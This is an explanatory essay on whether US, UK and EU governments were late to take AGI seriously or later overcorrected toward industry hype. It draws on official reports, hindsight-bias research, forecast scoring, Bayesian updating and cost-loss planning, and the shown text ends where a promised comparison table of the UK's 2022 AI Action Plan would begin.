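# Did governments update on AGI too late, or overcorrect toward hype?

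## The two charges against governments

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at most or all cognitive tasks. Governments' views on how soon it will arrive have changed a great deal. In October 2016 the White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) by the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across US federal agencies. The council agreed with what it took to be the consensus of private-sector experts that general AI would not arrive "for at least decades". Less than nine years later, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen recalled in *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (2025) that when officials negotiated the EU's current budget, they thought AI would not come close to human reasoning until about 2050. She then told her audience,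 "Now we expect this to happen already next year."

Some critics say governments updated too late, ignoring the evidence of AI progress until 2023. Others say governments then overcorrected by adopting expectations of near-term AGI that the evidence did not support.

### The charge of lateness

In *A New National Purpose* (2023), Tony Blair, a former British prime minister, and William Hague, a former foreign secretary, made the complaint most bluntly. They wrote that the UK's official advisers had failed to anticipate where AI was going, missing the transformer, the software design behind modern chatbots, and its use in large language models until OpenAI's ChatGPT was headline news. They added that recent AI strategies from the government, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Cambridge made little or no mention of AGI or language models. The UK's National AI Strategy of 2021 did,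 however, have a short passage on AGI risk. Blair and Hague blamed the choice of advisers. Neural networks, the family of methods that produced these systems, had been out of favour until about a decade before, particularly in Britain, and most people with real expertise worked at technology companies.

James W. Phillips, a former science adviser in Downing Street, says in *Mind games* (2023) that company researchers told his team they were much closer to superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human intelligence, than anyone was saying in public. Phillips was also a lead author of the Blair and Hague report, so his account is not independent of it. Hibbard (2016) had dissented from the official line earlier, arguing in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* that the White House publication's comparison of AI with mobile computing was far too modest. That paper appeared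 within seven weeks of the publication it criticized.

A few correct forecasts are not enough to show that governments updated too late. Officials must also have had evidence available before 2023 that was strong enough to outweigh the many specialists who expected otherwise. The White House report put expert estimates of AGI's arrival anywhere from 2030 to centuries away. An earlier warning must also have been useful, and the council argued in 2016 that the right near-term policies were "almost exactly the same" whether or not the long-term fears were justified. If that was correct, a forecast that was wrong by decades would have done the public very little harm. But the delay mattered if governments needed to start earlier on computing capacity or in-house expertise, which take years to build.

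### The charge of overcorrection

The opposite complaint is newer and is aimed mainly at the European Commission. In November 2025, RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment* reported that more than 70 AI scientists had asked von der Leyen to retract her statement, which they called industry "hype". More than 200 had signed by the time Shrishak and Birhane (2025) published *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*. They extended the criticism to the Commission's AI Continent plan, which likewise expects the next generation of models to bring a leap towards AGI, and argued that the Commission relies on the views of American technology executives whose companies profit from such beliefs.

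A more radical version of the charge is that there is nothing definite to forecast. *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) argues that AGI is a vague term that refers to no particular imminent technology and serves in practice to attract private capital and public spending. *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, makes the milder case that such an ill-defined term should not guide policy, and welcomes its absence from the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025. Because the plan does not use the term, critics cannot show from its wording alone that the charge applies to it, though a government can expect powerful AI without calling it AGI.

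The critics would have to show that officials believed the prediction or acted on it, rather than merely saying it in passing, and that the evidence available at the time did not support it. The industry's financial interest is a good reason to check its claims, but it does not make them false. Phillips noted in 2023 that the company heads' predictions had usually been right.

### Why both charges can hold

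The charges contradict each other only if they concern the same officials, the same date and the same prediction. A government can correct its forecast too late and still overcorrect, and von der Leyen's remark could be evidence for either charge. She conceded that the EU had fixed a long-term budget while expecting human-like reasoning around 2050, then immediately replaced that date with one so close that scientists asked her to withdraw it.

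What governments say about AGI can also differ from how they prepare for it. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a study for the policy research organisations RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, observed that senior European policymakers now talk openly of AI nearing human level. It also found that European governments had little capacity to follow progress at the leading companies, and that Europe hosted only 5 per cent of the world's AI computing infrastructure. On that account, European leaders talked about AGI early but were late to prepare for it. Both charges could also be wrong, if officials in 2016 and in 2025 fairly assessed the evidence available to them.

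### What counts as AGI

The term "AGI" began in technical papers and its meaning has since shifted, as Musser observed in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. METR's *AGI*, a briefing from a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, collects several definitions. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed five levels, from "emerging" to "superhuman", and put ChatGPT on the lowest. Other definitions use economic results instead of ability, such as 100 billion dollars in profits or 10 per cent growth in the world economy.

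*A Definition of AGI*, by a team of more than thirty researchers including Hendrycks and Song, defines AGI as AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To score systems against that definition, the team took ten areas of ability from a standard psychological theory of human cognition, including reasoning, memory and perception, and gave each a weight of 10 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and its successor GPT-5 scored 57 per cent. Because the weights are equal, a system that surpasses every living mathematician still earns no more than ten points for mathematics, and poor long-term memory limits its total however strong its other abilities are.

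Capable people came to opposite conclusions about the AI of early 2026, in large part because they applied different standards. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) claimed that "by reasonable standards" generally intelligent machines already exist (quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, compared the systems of those months with four prominent definitions, including OpenAI's and the ten-part score, and found that they met none. He compared the systems with people skilled at each task, not people picked at random, and counted weaknesses such as difficulty managing a project over several days as disqualifying.

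Stronger systems have not settled the matter. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said it had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither man gave a definition or a test. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reported that some specialists rejected the claim.

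Whether the two official statements were wrong depends almost entirely on the definition of AGI. By Chen and colleagues' standard, the White House's "at least decades" proved wrong in under ten years. By the wording of OpenAI's charter, proving it wrong would require showing that AI outperforms people at most paid work, and Todd thought this was clearly not so in early 2026. The council's covering letter called human-level machine intelligence "very unlikely" within 20 years, a period that runs to 2036. Von der Leyen spoke of AI that would "approach human reasoning", not of AGI, so the absence of AGI in 2026 does not show that she was wrong. Reasoning is only one of the ten areas in Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme, and "approach" sets no threshold. The missing threshold is a fault in her prediction, because it makes the prediction very hard to get wrong.

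### Language models and scaling

Most of the argument about lateness concerns language models. A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. To produce an answer, the software picks one of these words or pieces, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, a very large set of adjustable numbers that the White House report compared to knobs on the front of a box. Training adjusts these numbers, over an enormous quantity of text, until the predictions improve.

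Developers scale a model by increasing the number of parameters, the amount of training data and the computing power used for training. METR attributes much of the recent improvement in language models to scaling, and some to better algorithms. Negele and colleagues recount that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, wrote fluent prose but struggled to multiply three-digit numbers. Five years later, the best models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

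The charge that governments updated too late is much stronger because growth in computing power is fairly easy to extrapolate. Blair and Hague worked from the figure that the computing power used in the largest training runs was doubling roughly every six months. Ten years at that pace is 20 doublings, or about a millionfold increase. They did not expect the pace to hold in full, but even much slower growth would have meant machines far more powerful than those of 2023.

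The harder step is inferring ability from computing power. A scaling law describes how a model's measured error in predicting text falls as computing power, data and model size grow. Nobody can use it to work out when a model will be able to run a laboratory or a ministry. According to METR, some researchers believe that a few more years of scaling will produce AGI, while others believe that it requires fundamentally new methods. Blair and Hague themselves allowed for the second possibility. An official who knew all about scaling in 2021 could therefore still have doubted that AGI was close, so anyone who accuses governments of lateness has to specify whether officials should have known about scaling or known that AGI was close.

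### Forecasts, planning assumptions and rhetoric

Much of the disagreement comes from mistaking one kind of statement for another. A capability forecast predicts what AI systems will be able to do by a certain date. The council's forecast of "very unlikely" within 20 years is an example, and it will eventually prove right or wrong.

A forecast of economic effects also needs assumptions about how fast firms adopt the technology and how far they let it replace staff. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which British officials use to test their policies, separates these assumptions from capability. In two of its five scenarios, AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks by 2030, but in one of them people stay involved in most work and many new jobs appear, while in the other AI displaces a large proportion of cognitive workers. A minister could therefore predict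 AI's capabilities correctly and still be badly wrong about unemployment. Definitions of AGI based on profits or growth hide this, because under them slow adoption counts as a lack of intelligence.

A planning assumption is a possibility that a government prepares for, whether or not it is the most likely outcome. The Government Office for Science stated that its scenarios are not predictions, and gave no likelihoods. In one of them, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029. It would be a mistake to treat that scenario as a failed prediction if this doesn't happen. A better test is whether the preparation is worth its cost. Preparation that costs C and would avert a loss of L from an event with probability p is worthwhile, on average, when p × L is greater than C. If the loss is a hundred times the cost, any probability above 1 per cent is enough. A government can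 therefore think near-term AGI improbable and still be right to plan for it. Negele and colleagues also present AGI as a planning scenario, but they give a plausible window of 2030 to 2040 or earlier, which is a forecast and could be wrong.

A statement about AI can also be rhetoric, used to support an argument about something else. Von der Leyen was asking for a more flexible EU budget, since 90 per cent of the current one is allocated in advance, and she used AI to show how fast the world can change. Immediately afterwards, she said that nobody could determine where innovation would lead by the end of the next budget. This context softens the remark but doesn't excuse it. *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* (2025) used the words "Some expect" in February. By May she said "we expect" and gave a date, which listeners could fairly take as a forecast.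 The similar passage in the AI Continent plan is harder to explain as rhetoric, because the Commission wrote it into a policy document.

### Chronology

The verdict on an official may also depend on whether the official is judged by the evidence available at the time, by how things stood at the end of 2025, or by how they stand in December 2026.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2016 | The White House publishes the National Science and Technology Council's report on the future of AI. |
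| 2020 | OpenAI presents GPT-3, an early large language model. |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT. |
| 2023 | The UK launches a £100 million AI taskforce in April. Blair and Hague publish their report in June. The UK hosts an international AI summit at Bletchley Park in November. |
| February 2024 | A House of Lords committee publishes a report on large language models. |
| 2025 | Von der Leyen addresses the EU budget conference in May. The White House issues its AI Action Plan in July. OpenAI releases GPT-5 in August. Scientists ask von der Leyen for a retraction in November. |
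| 2026 | Chen and colleagues publish their comment in February. The Government Office for Science issues new scenarios in June. OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra in September. |

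## How to judge an official forecast without hindsight

Readers today know about ChatGPT, which makes the White House's 2016 forecast look worse than it may have looked to a careful reader at the time. People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how foreseeable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. This bias especially makes the charge that governments updated too late seem stronger, because most critics made that charge after ChatGPT came out.

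### Fischhoff's experiments

Baruch Fischhoff measured the effect of hindsight in a 1975 paper, later reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). Students in Israel read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and a list of four possible outcomes. One group read nothing more. Four other groups each read that a different outcome had happened, so three of them read something false. Everyone then estimated from the passage how probable each outcome had been.

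Students who did not know the outcome gave a British victory a 33.8 per cent chance on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57.2 per cent. The Gurkhas did not win, but students who had read that they did gave that outcome a 38.4 per cent chance, compared with 21.3 per cent among students who had read no outcome. Fischhoff ran the design six times, which allowed 24 such comparisons. In all 24, students rated an outcome as more likely if they had read that it happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The outcome they read also changed which facts seemed important to them. Students who had read of a British victory gave much more weight to a sentence about British officers learning caution "only after sharp reverses" than those who had read of a Gurkha victory.

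Fischhoff then tested whether people could set aside their knowledge of an outcome. He told 80 students an outcome and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it, and their estimates for that outcome were still 9.2 points too high. He asked another 94 to guess the answers of students elsewhere who had not known the outcome. Those who knew an outcome guessed 8.7 points higher for it than those who did not. A critic who says officials in 2021 must have seen what was coming is also trying to judge what people expected before they knew the outcome.

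Attempts to repeat the second experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one success, with 890 participants and a fairly large effect, and two failures. One failure is *Hindsight Bias* (Seda et al., 2025), which found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, and only a small effect with all the comparisons pooled. The summary of the other failure is so similar that it may describe the same participants. Researchers have found the bias in many other settings, including medical diagnosis and labour disputes, so there is little doubt that it exists, but the effect may not always be 10.8 points.

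People may be able to correct for hindsight bias. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants who knew an outcome initially put its probability at about 59 per cent. When they were told to judge as if they did not know the outcome, the figure fell to about 49 per cent, a drop as large as the usual bias.

The safer remedy is to judge a statement by what its author could have known that day, using documents written at the time rather than people's memories. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and a colleague asked people how likely various events were to happen on the trips. Months later, the same people remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to the events they believed had happened. Phillips published his account of the warnings from company researchers in 2023, after ChatGPT's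 release, so it needs support from earlier records.

It is reasonable to revise some judgments after an event. Fischhoff's later essay, *Hindsight bias*, distinguishes the bias from what people can legitimately learn by knowing the outcome. A reader in 2026 has learned a great deal about how far AI could improve in ten years and should use that knowledge in the next forecast, but it is a mistake to assume that officials had it in 2016. That mistake can also encourage overcorrection. According to *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), people who underestimate how much an event taught them become overconfident, because the past seems unsurprising to them. Someone who decides that ChatGPT was obvious all along may therefore trust the next confident prediction too much.

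### Words, definitions and dates

Officials usually forecast in words, and readers interpret the same words very differently. British intelligence analysts therefore tie a fixed set of terms to ranges of probability. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) contains the current version of this probability yardstick.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | above 0 to about 5 per cent |
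| Highly unlikely | about 10 to 20 per cent |
| Unlikely | about 25 to 35 per cent |
| Realistic possibility | about 40 to just under 50 per cent |
| Likely or probable | about 55 to 75 per cent |
| Highly likely | about 80 to 90 per cent |
| Almost certain | about 95 to just under 100 per cent |

The analysts express probabilities in words because a figure such as 55 per cent would suggest more precision than they have. The ranges have gaps between them because nobody can reliably tell 21 per cent from 24. The analysts rate their confidence separately, as high, moderate or low, based on the quality of the evidence and how fast the situation is changing. A forecast of 10 per cent held with low confidence may change a lot after the next piece of news.

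In 2016 the White House council called human-level machine intelligence "very unlikely" within 20 years. It was not using this scale, which doesn't include that phrase, and the nearest terms cover everything from almost zero to 20 per cent. An official who meant 1 per cent and one who meant 20 per cent could both have agreed with the council's statement, though the evidence that followed counted far more heavily against the first estimate.

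Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, observed that "quite possible" could mean a probability anywhere from one in ten to seven in ten. They recommended forecasts that pass a clairvoyance test, meaning that someone who could see the future could tell you whether the forecast comes true without asking what you meant. "AI will approach human reasoning" is much more interesting to a minister than "An AI system will score above 90 per cent on this named exam by 31 December 2026", but only the second forecast passes the test.

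Suppose a minister said in 2021 that human-level AI was "a realistic possibility by 2030". A critic who accepts Chen and colleagues' view that such AI had arrived by early 2026 could call the minister complacent for giving less than an even chance to something that came four years early. Another critic, who uses the definition of such AI in OpenAI's charter and finds in 2030 that people still do most paid work better, could call the same sentence hype.

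Whether a forecast was reasonable depends on the evidence available when it was made. Later events can show only how accurate it was. Von der Leyen's prediction was for 2026, so the scientists who asked her to withdraw it in November 2025 could not yet appeal to the outcome. They had to argue that she lacked evidence when she spoke, a fair complaint that would remain fair even if she turned out to be right.

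### Scoring forecasts

When forecasters do give numbers, the usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed it for forecasts of rain, as Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. For events that either happen or do not, the common form is

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (p − x)²

where n is the number of forecasts, p is the probability given to each event, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible score. (Brier's original version also counted the probability of the event not happening, which doubles the result.)

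Suppose an official gives three events chances of 80, 30 and 10 per cent, and the first and third happen but the second does not. The squared errors are 0.04, 0.09 and 0.81, which average 0.31. Someone who knew nothing and said 50 per cent each time would have scored better, at 0.25. The official may still have been a sensible forecaster, because one surprise caused most of the error, and it would take many more forecasts to tell.

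Brier wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to misstate their beliefs. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability q but announces p, their expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest, and therefore best, when p equals q. Exaggerating to attract attention and hedging to avoid blame both make the expected score worse.

### Why one outcome proves little

A forecast of 10 per cent allows for the event to happen one time in ten. Tetlock and Mellers pointed out that a single outcome can strictly refute only a forecast of zero or 100 per cent. Fischhoff similarly noted that nobody can prove a person wrong for saying that the chance of nuclear war in the 1960s was 7 per cent.

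An outcome can still be evidence for one forecaster over another, but the evidence is very weak when a rare event fails to happen. Suppose one official gives AGI a 5 per cent chance of arriving by 2036 and another gives it 20 per cent. If AGI has not arrived by then, a reader who had thought them equally credible should favour the first by only 54 to 46, because the first had given that outcome a 95 per cent chance and the second 80 per cent. If AGI has arrived, the reader should favour the second by 80 to 20. Years without AGI are therefore weak evidence that people who gave it a small chance were exaggerating, though they are strong evidence against someone who said it was almost certain.

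Scoring many forecasts together avoids this problem. Tetlock and Mellers wanted intelligence agencies to check calibration, for example whether events given an 80 per cent chance happen about 80 per cent of the time. A batch of forecasts, such as the one a House of Lords committee made in 2024, is therefore better evidence of official judgment than a single remark in a speech. A batch can still mislead if all its forecasts depend on the same assumption. Ten predictions that all assume rapid progress in language models will tend to succeed or fail together.

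### How far an official should have moved

Anyone who says governments updated too late assumes that good evidence should have changed officials' minds. Bayes' rule gives the size of that change. The updated odds that a claim is true equal the starting probability, written as odds, multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

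Suppose an official gives AGI a 5 per cent chance of arriving within 20 years. The odds are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. A striking result then appears, and the official judges it three times as likely if AGI is that near than if it is not. The new odds are 3 to 19, a probability of 3/22, or about 14 per cent.

This official has nearly tripled the probability, as the evidence warranted, and still thinks AGI very improbable. On the British yardstick, the view has moved from "remote chance" to "highly unlikely", and a critic reading the two statements years later could easily mistake them for stubbornness. Raising a 5 per cent belief above 50 per cent would take evidence more than 19 times as likely if AGI were near as if it were not. Three independent results, each three times as likely if AGI were near, would raise it to about 59 per cent, but five reports of the same improvement in language models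 would count as only one result.

The updated estimate depends heavily on the starting point. An official who began at 20 per cent would reach 43 per cent on the same single result. The ratio compares how likely a result is if AGI is near with how likely it is if AGI is distant. A language model that writes fluent prose is impressive, but if you would expect one whether AGI was five years away or fifty, it should barely change your estimate.

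Fischhoff calculated that telling his students an outcome roughly doubled the odds they gave it, and that the effect was greater for outcomes that had seemed unlikely. A critic in 2026 could therefore read a 5 per cent forecast that was fair in 2016 and feel that it should have been nearly 10 per cent, without any new evidence from 2016.

### Preparing for something improbable

If preparing would prevent the whole loss, L, it is worthwhile on average when the probability of the loss, p, multiplied by L is greater than the cost of preparing, C. Preparing usually prevents only a share of the loss, m, so p must be greater than C / (m × L).

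Suppose that spending £100 million now would halve a £10 billion loss from the early arrival of AGI. It would save £5 billion if AGI arrived early, so it is worthwhile once the probability of that exceeds 2 per cent. At 5 per cent, the expected saving is £250 million. The official in the last example should have supported the spending before the new evidence appeared, even while saying that early AGI was a remote chance. A government can prepare for early AGI without expecting it, so critics need more than its precautions to show that it has accepted the industry's predictions.

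Users of weather forecasts reason in the same way. Palmer and Richardson, in *Decisions, decisions…!*, give the example of a precaution that costs a tenth of the loss it prevents, which is worth taking whenever the chance of bad weather is above 10 per cent. When the chance is just above 10 per cent, people are right to take the precaution even though they will waste their money almost nine times in ten.

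In British emergency planning, the likelihood attached to a risk is the chance of its "reasonable worst-case scenario", a version chosen for its severity, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*. Before 2009, the UK had planned for influenza up to a worst case in which half the population fell ill and 2.5 per cent of the sick died. The 2009 swine flu pandemic killed 457 people in the UK. The total bill was £1.2 billion, of which Williams (2010) reported that £654.75 million had gone on advance preparations. Critics were angry at the cost, and most of the vaccine stockpile went unused, as Research Professional News' *Swine flu review in 2010 called for a wiser vaccine plan* recounts. But the official review, *The 2009 Influenza Pandemic* (Hine, 2010), judged the preparations good value and the response proportionate. Hine wrote that she had a responsibility to use hindsight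 "sparingly", meaning that a mild pandemic did not prove that planning for a severe one had been a mistake.

### Does this justify preparing for anything?

The obvious objection is that this cost-benefit test is too easy to pass. If the imagined loss rises from £10 billion to £10 trillion and everything else stays the same, the £100 million is worth spending at a probability of 1 in 50,000. Anyone seeking money to prevent a catastrophe can therefore pass the test by assuming a larger loss. The objection is serious for AGI because nobody can measure the loss, or say with much confidence what share of it a given programme would prevent.

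AGI competes with other risks for the same money. If spending £100 million on AGI has an expected saving of £250 million, and spending the same sum on pandemics has an expected saving of £400 million, a government with only £100 million should choose pandemics, even though both expected savings exceed the cost. Governments also refuse to consider some risks at all. A document released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) shows that the UK's National Security Risk Assessment generally includes a risk only if there is evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of it happening in the next year. That probability is low, but the government still requires evidence for it.

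The simple formula leaves out the harm done by false alarms. Suppose the AGI programme includes rules that hold back useful products, at a cost of £300 million if AGI does not come. Preparing now pays only when p × £5 billion is greater than £100 million + (1 − p) × £300 million, which raises the threshold from 2 per cent to about 7.5 per cent. The official should now wait at 5 per cent but act at 14 per cent, so the new evidence changes the right decision even though AGI remains improbable.

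Wrong forecasts also damage an agency's credibility. Tetlock and Mellers described how critics attacked American intelligence agencies for missing the September 2001 attacks, then for seeing weapons in Iraq that did not exist. An agency can respond to the first kind of criticism by warning more readily, which produces false alarms, and to the second by warning less, which produces misses. Neither change makes it better at telling real threats from imaginary ones. The two charges about AGI could follow the same pattern, since a government embarrassed by ChatGPT might have become readier to repeat predictions without getting better at assessing them.

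Some preparations are easier to defend because a government can undo them. Contributors to Hine's review, in a chapter later released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), said it had been hard to scale down a plan built for a worse pandemic. CIDRAP's *UK pandemic review cites lessons learned for future planning* (2010) reported that Hine recommended break clauses in all future vaccine contracts. For AGI, hiring a small team to test models is easier to reverse than building a large data centre. The cost-loss argument therefore does not justify preparing for every possibility. It is only as good as the estimates that go into it, so a government that relies on it ought to publish them.

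### Criteria for late, excessive and reasonable

The UK's Covid-19 inquiry is a good model for establishing that a government acted too late. In *Module 2 Report*, Hallett summed up the response of the country's four governments as "too little, too late". She identified when the warning signs were there and called February 2020 a lost month. She then named measures the governments could have taken sooner, and cited an estimate that locking down a week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England in the first wave. She did not excuse the governments for relying partly on misleading assurances that the country was well prepared. She was harsher about the second wave because they had already been through the first.

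Nobody can calculate the harm from a year's delay over AGI nearly that precisely. But the same steps apply, and the table sets them out separately for what officials said and what governments did.

| Verdict | Forecast | Preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Late | Evidence available by that date called for a clearly higher probability, or a clearly earlier arrival, than the official gave. | At a probability that the evidence supported, a feasible measure was already worth its cost, and waiting did harm. |
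| Excessive | The official gave a clearly higher probability, or a clearly earlier arrival, than the evidence supported. | Even at the highest probability that the evidence supported, the expected benefit did not cover the cost, counting false alarms and better uses of the money. |
| Reasonable | The forecast fell within the range that the evidence allowed, whatever happened later. | The expected benefit covered those costs at a probability within that range, whatever happened later. |

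An official who agreed with most specialists of the time has a strong defence, but not a complete one if strong contrary evidence was available and nobody in government looked at it. Evidence held only by companies counts against officials only if they saw it or could have obtained it. If a statement is so loose that a critic could call it either late or excessive, the fair criticism is that it was vague. The UK government's *PHIA common analytical standards* already require intelligence analysts to explain their terms and to separate judgments based on information from those based on assumptions. It is reasonable to ask the same of a minister who predicts AGI.

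An official can make a reasonable forecast and still be late to prepare. In the example above, acting was worthwhile at 7.5 per cent or more, so this would be true of an official who reached 14 per cent and then did nothing because AGI was still "highly unlikely".

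## What official documents said about AGI from 2016 to 2022

American and British officials wrote about AGI several times before ChatGPT appeared, and readers can use those documents to check the claim that governments updated too late. Most of these officials thought AGI was far off. They had also heard the opposite view, and in 2021 the UK government promised to watch for signs that AGI was near.

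### The White House in 2016

The National Science and Technology Council thought AGI was at least decades away, partly because that was the consensus of private-sector experts. It also saw "a broad chasm" between general AI and narrow AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks, and thought that decades of attempts to turn narrow AI into general AI had achieved very little. It concluded that worries about superintelligence should have "little impact on current policy", though it wanted some research on longer-term capabilities. These passages appear in *White House submissions and report on AI safety*, a set of excerpts published by MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI.

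The council also cited evidence for an earlier date, a survey in which half of the AI researchers thought human-level AI at least 50 per cent likely by 2040. That is barely consistent with "at least decades" and conflicts with the covering letter, which called such AI "very unlikely" within 20 years. If "very unlikely" means at most 20 per cent, a researcher who thought human-level AI 50 per cent likely by 2040 could agree with the letter only by assigning at least 30 percentage points to the four years from 2036 to 2040. The council called the survey's predictions highly uncertain and sided with the private sector.

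Officials were therefore also deferring to industry in 2016, but industry then thought AGI was distant. When the White House asked for outside views, the US Chamber of Commerce replied that fears of rogue AI rested on a misunderstanding of the technology. The Chamber had an interest in saying so, because governments have less reason to regulate a remote danger. The academics mostly agreed. Stephen Smith, replying for the main association of AI researchers, wrote that most of them were sceptical about superintelligence, and Sven Koenig, replying for another professional body, wrote that it was decades away and might never come. Even Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI, who wanted public money for research on giving AI its users' values, described this research as important "over the very long term".

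Hibbard objected to the council's view of AI's impact. He argued that human minds have a physical basis, so technology will eventually produce better minds, which will do every job better and more cheaply than people. He gave no date for AGI, so he and the council could both have been right. He also suspected that the officials were knowingly understating AI's impact to avoid alarming the public, but he offered no evidence.

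The council asked researchers how a government could tell that AGI was getting closer. They suggested three signs: one system succeeding at a wider range of loosely defined tasks, one method replacing several specialised ones, and progress on transfer learning, which means applying what a system has learned to a new kind of problem. The council recommended that one of its subcommittees monitor AI and report regularly to senior officials, especially on milestones. At about the same time, President Obama told *Wired* that it would be prudent to think about such benchmarks, though he expected them to matter over "three decades, five decades", if ever. In 2020, GPT-3 arguably showed part of the second and third signs, because a single model could do many language tasks that had once needed separate systems. This was a good reason to revisit the forecast, though it did not prove that AGI was near.

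### The House of Lords in 2018

In *AI in the UK* (2018), the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence defined AGI as a machine "intellectually indistinguishable from a human being". Citing the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, it reported "little to no progress" towards one. It used "artificial intelligence" to mean narrow AI unless it stated otherwise. The committee wrote that it had discussed superintelligent machines but thought the real opportunities and risks were "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature".

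The members were aware of the subject, having visited the AI company DeepMind in September 2017 and taken evidence from Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* had done most to publicise the danger. But they also knew that the Alvey Programme, a £350 million effort in computing and AI that the government launched in 1983, had failed to make Britain's IT firms more competitive. Since AI had repeatedly gone through booms followed by "winters" of disillusionment, the committee advised caution about the current excitement.

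The committee was also unsure about deep learning, the method behind most of the recent progress in AI, which uses neural networks with many layers. Some witnesses doubted that it would keep producing advances at the same rate. Deep learning needed a lot of data and processing power, and the price of processing power was no longer falling as fast. Transfer learning, in which a system applies what it learned on one task to another, remained difficult. The Foundation for Responsible Robotics suggested that the technology might plateau "once all the low hanging fruit has been picked", and the committee noted that even Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, had warned that the deep learning revolution might be ending. More optimistic witnesses pointed to new chips designed for AI.

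The committee concluded that deep learning might be distracting researchers from whatever would produce the next big advance, and it asked the government and universities to support other kinds of AI research as well. Given such divided evidence, this was a sensible hedge against deep learning stalling, but it did much less to prepare Britain for the possibility that deep learning would keep working.

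Within days of the committee's report, the British think tank The Entrepreneurs Network published *Artificial Intelligence?* (2018), which criticised the committee for passing over superintelligence. The UK Government showed no more interest in the subject when it replied that June. *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee’s Report* (2018) answered the recommendations one by one but did not mention AGI in its answers on research, jobs, criminal misuse or regulation. It responded to the warning about deep learning by listing funding, including a package worth up to £0.95 billion, without saying whether it agreed with the warning. It also announced a group of ministers who would "scan the horizon" for areas where regulation needed to adapt to new technology.

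### The American commission of 2021

GPT-3 had appeared by the time the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) finished its work. Congress had created the commission through a 2018 defence bill, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, chaired it, according to The Washington Times (2021). The law required the commission's 15 members to consider "the future evolution of AI", among many other things, according to NSCAI's *Preface*. They submitted their final report on 1 March 2021 after a unanimous vote, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021).

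In *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, a chapter of that report, the NSCAI commissioners admitted that few people five years earlier, in 2016, "would have predicted the recent breakthroughs in natural language understanding". They cited the GPT-3 paper and saw "no AI slowdown in sight". Their admission partly defends the White House council, which they had no obvious reason to protect. But anyone surprised by those breakthroughs should also be less sure that the next few years will be uneventful.

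The commissioners were more cautious about AGI itself. They listed "more general" AI as one of five frontiers of research, but wrote that existing systems had narrow skills fundamentally different from human abilities, and that even the best lacked common sense. In a note on the limits of machine learning, they added that such systems learn narrow tasks and do not generalise to related problems. That was true of most AI in 2021, but less so of GPT-3, which OpenAI had presented as able to learn new tasks from a few examples.

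Although the commission did not predict AGI, it urged the government to prepare quickly and spend billions of dollars on AI because it feared that China would overtake the United States.

### Britain's promise to keep watch

In February 2021, the UK's *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to a follow-up report by the Lords, listed "AI monitoring" as a planned job for the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, an official advisory body. Ministers were still consulting on whether the centre should do it.

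The UK Government's *National AI Strategy*, published in September 2021, said the government took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning AGI whose aims conflict with people's. It conceded that AGI might seem like science fiction, and that since the 1950s researchers had kept promising it was "about 20 years away". The strategy's first concern was existing AI, but it also said it was "critical to watch the evolution of the technology" and promised "a more precise and timely approach to monitoring progress on AI".

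The strategy gives no date or probability for AGI, so it cannot be a mistaken forecast. It reads as a reasonable planning assumption, and the government that wrote it clearly knew about the risk.

The UK Government's *National AI Strategy – AI Action Plan* (July 2022) was the first progress report on the National AI Strategy, published ten months earlier. The table compares some of the strategy's promises with what ministers reported.

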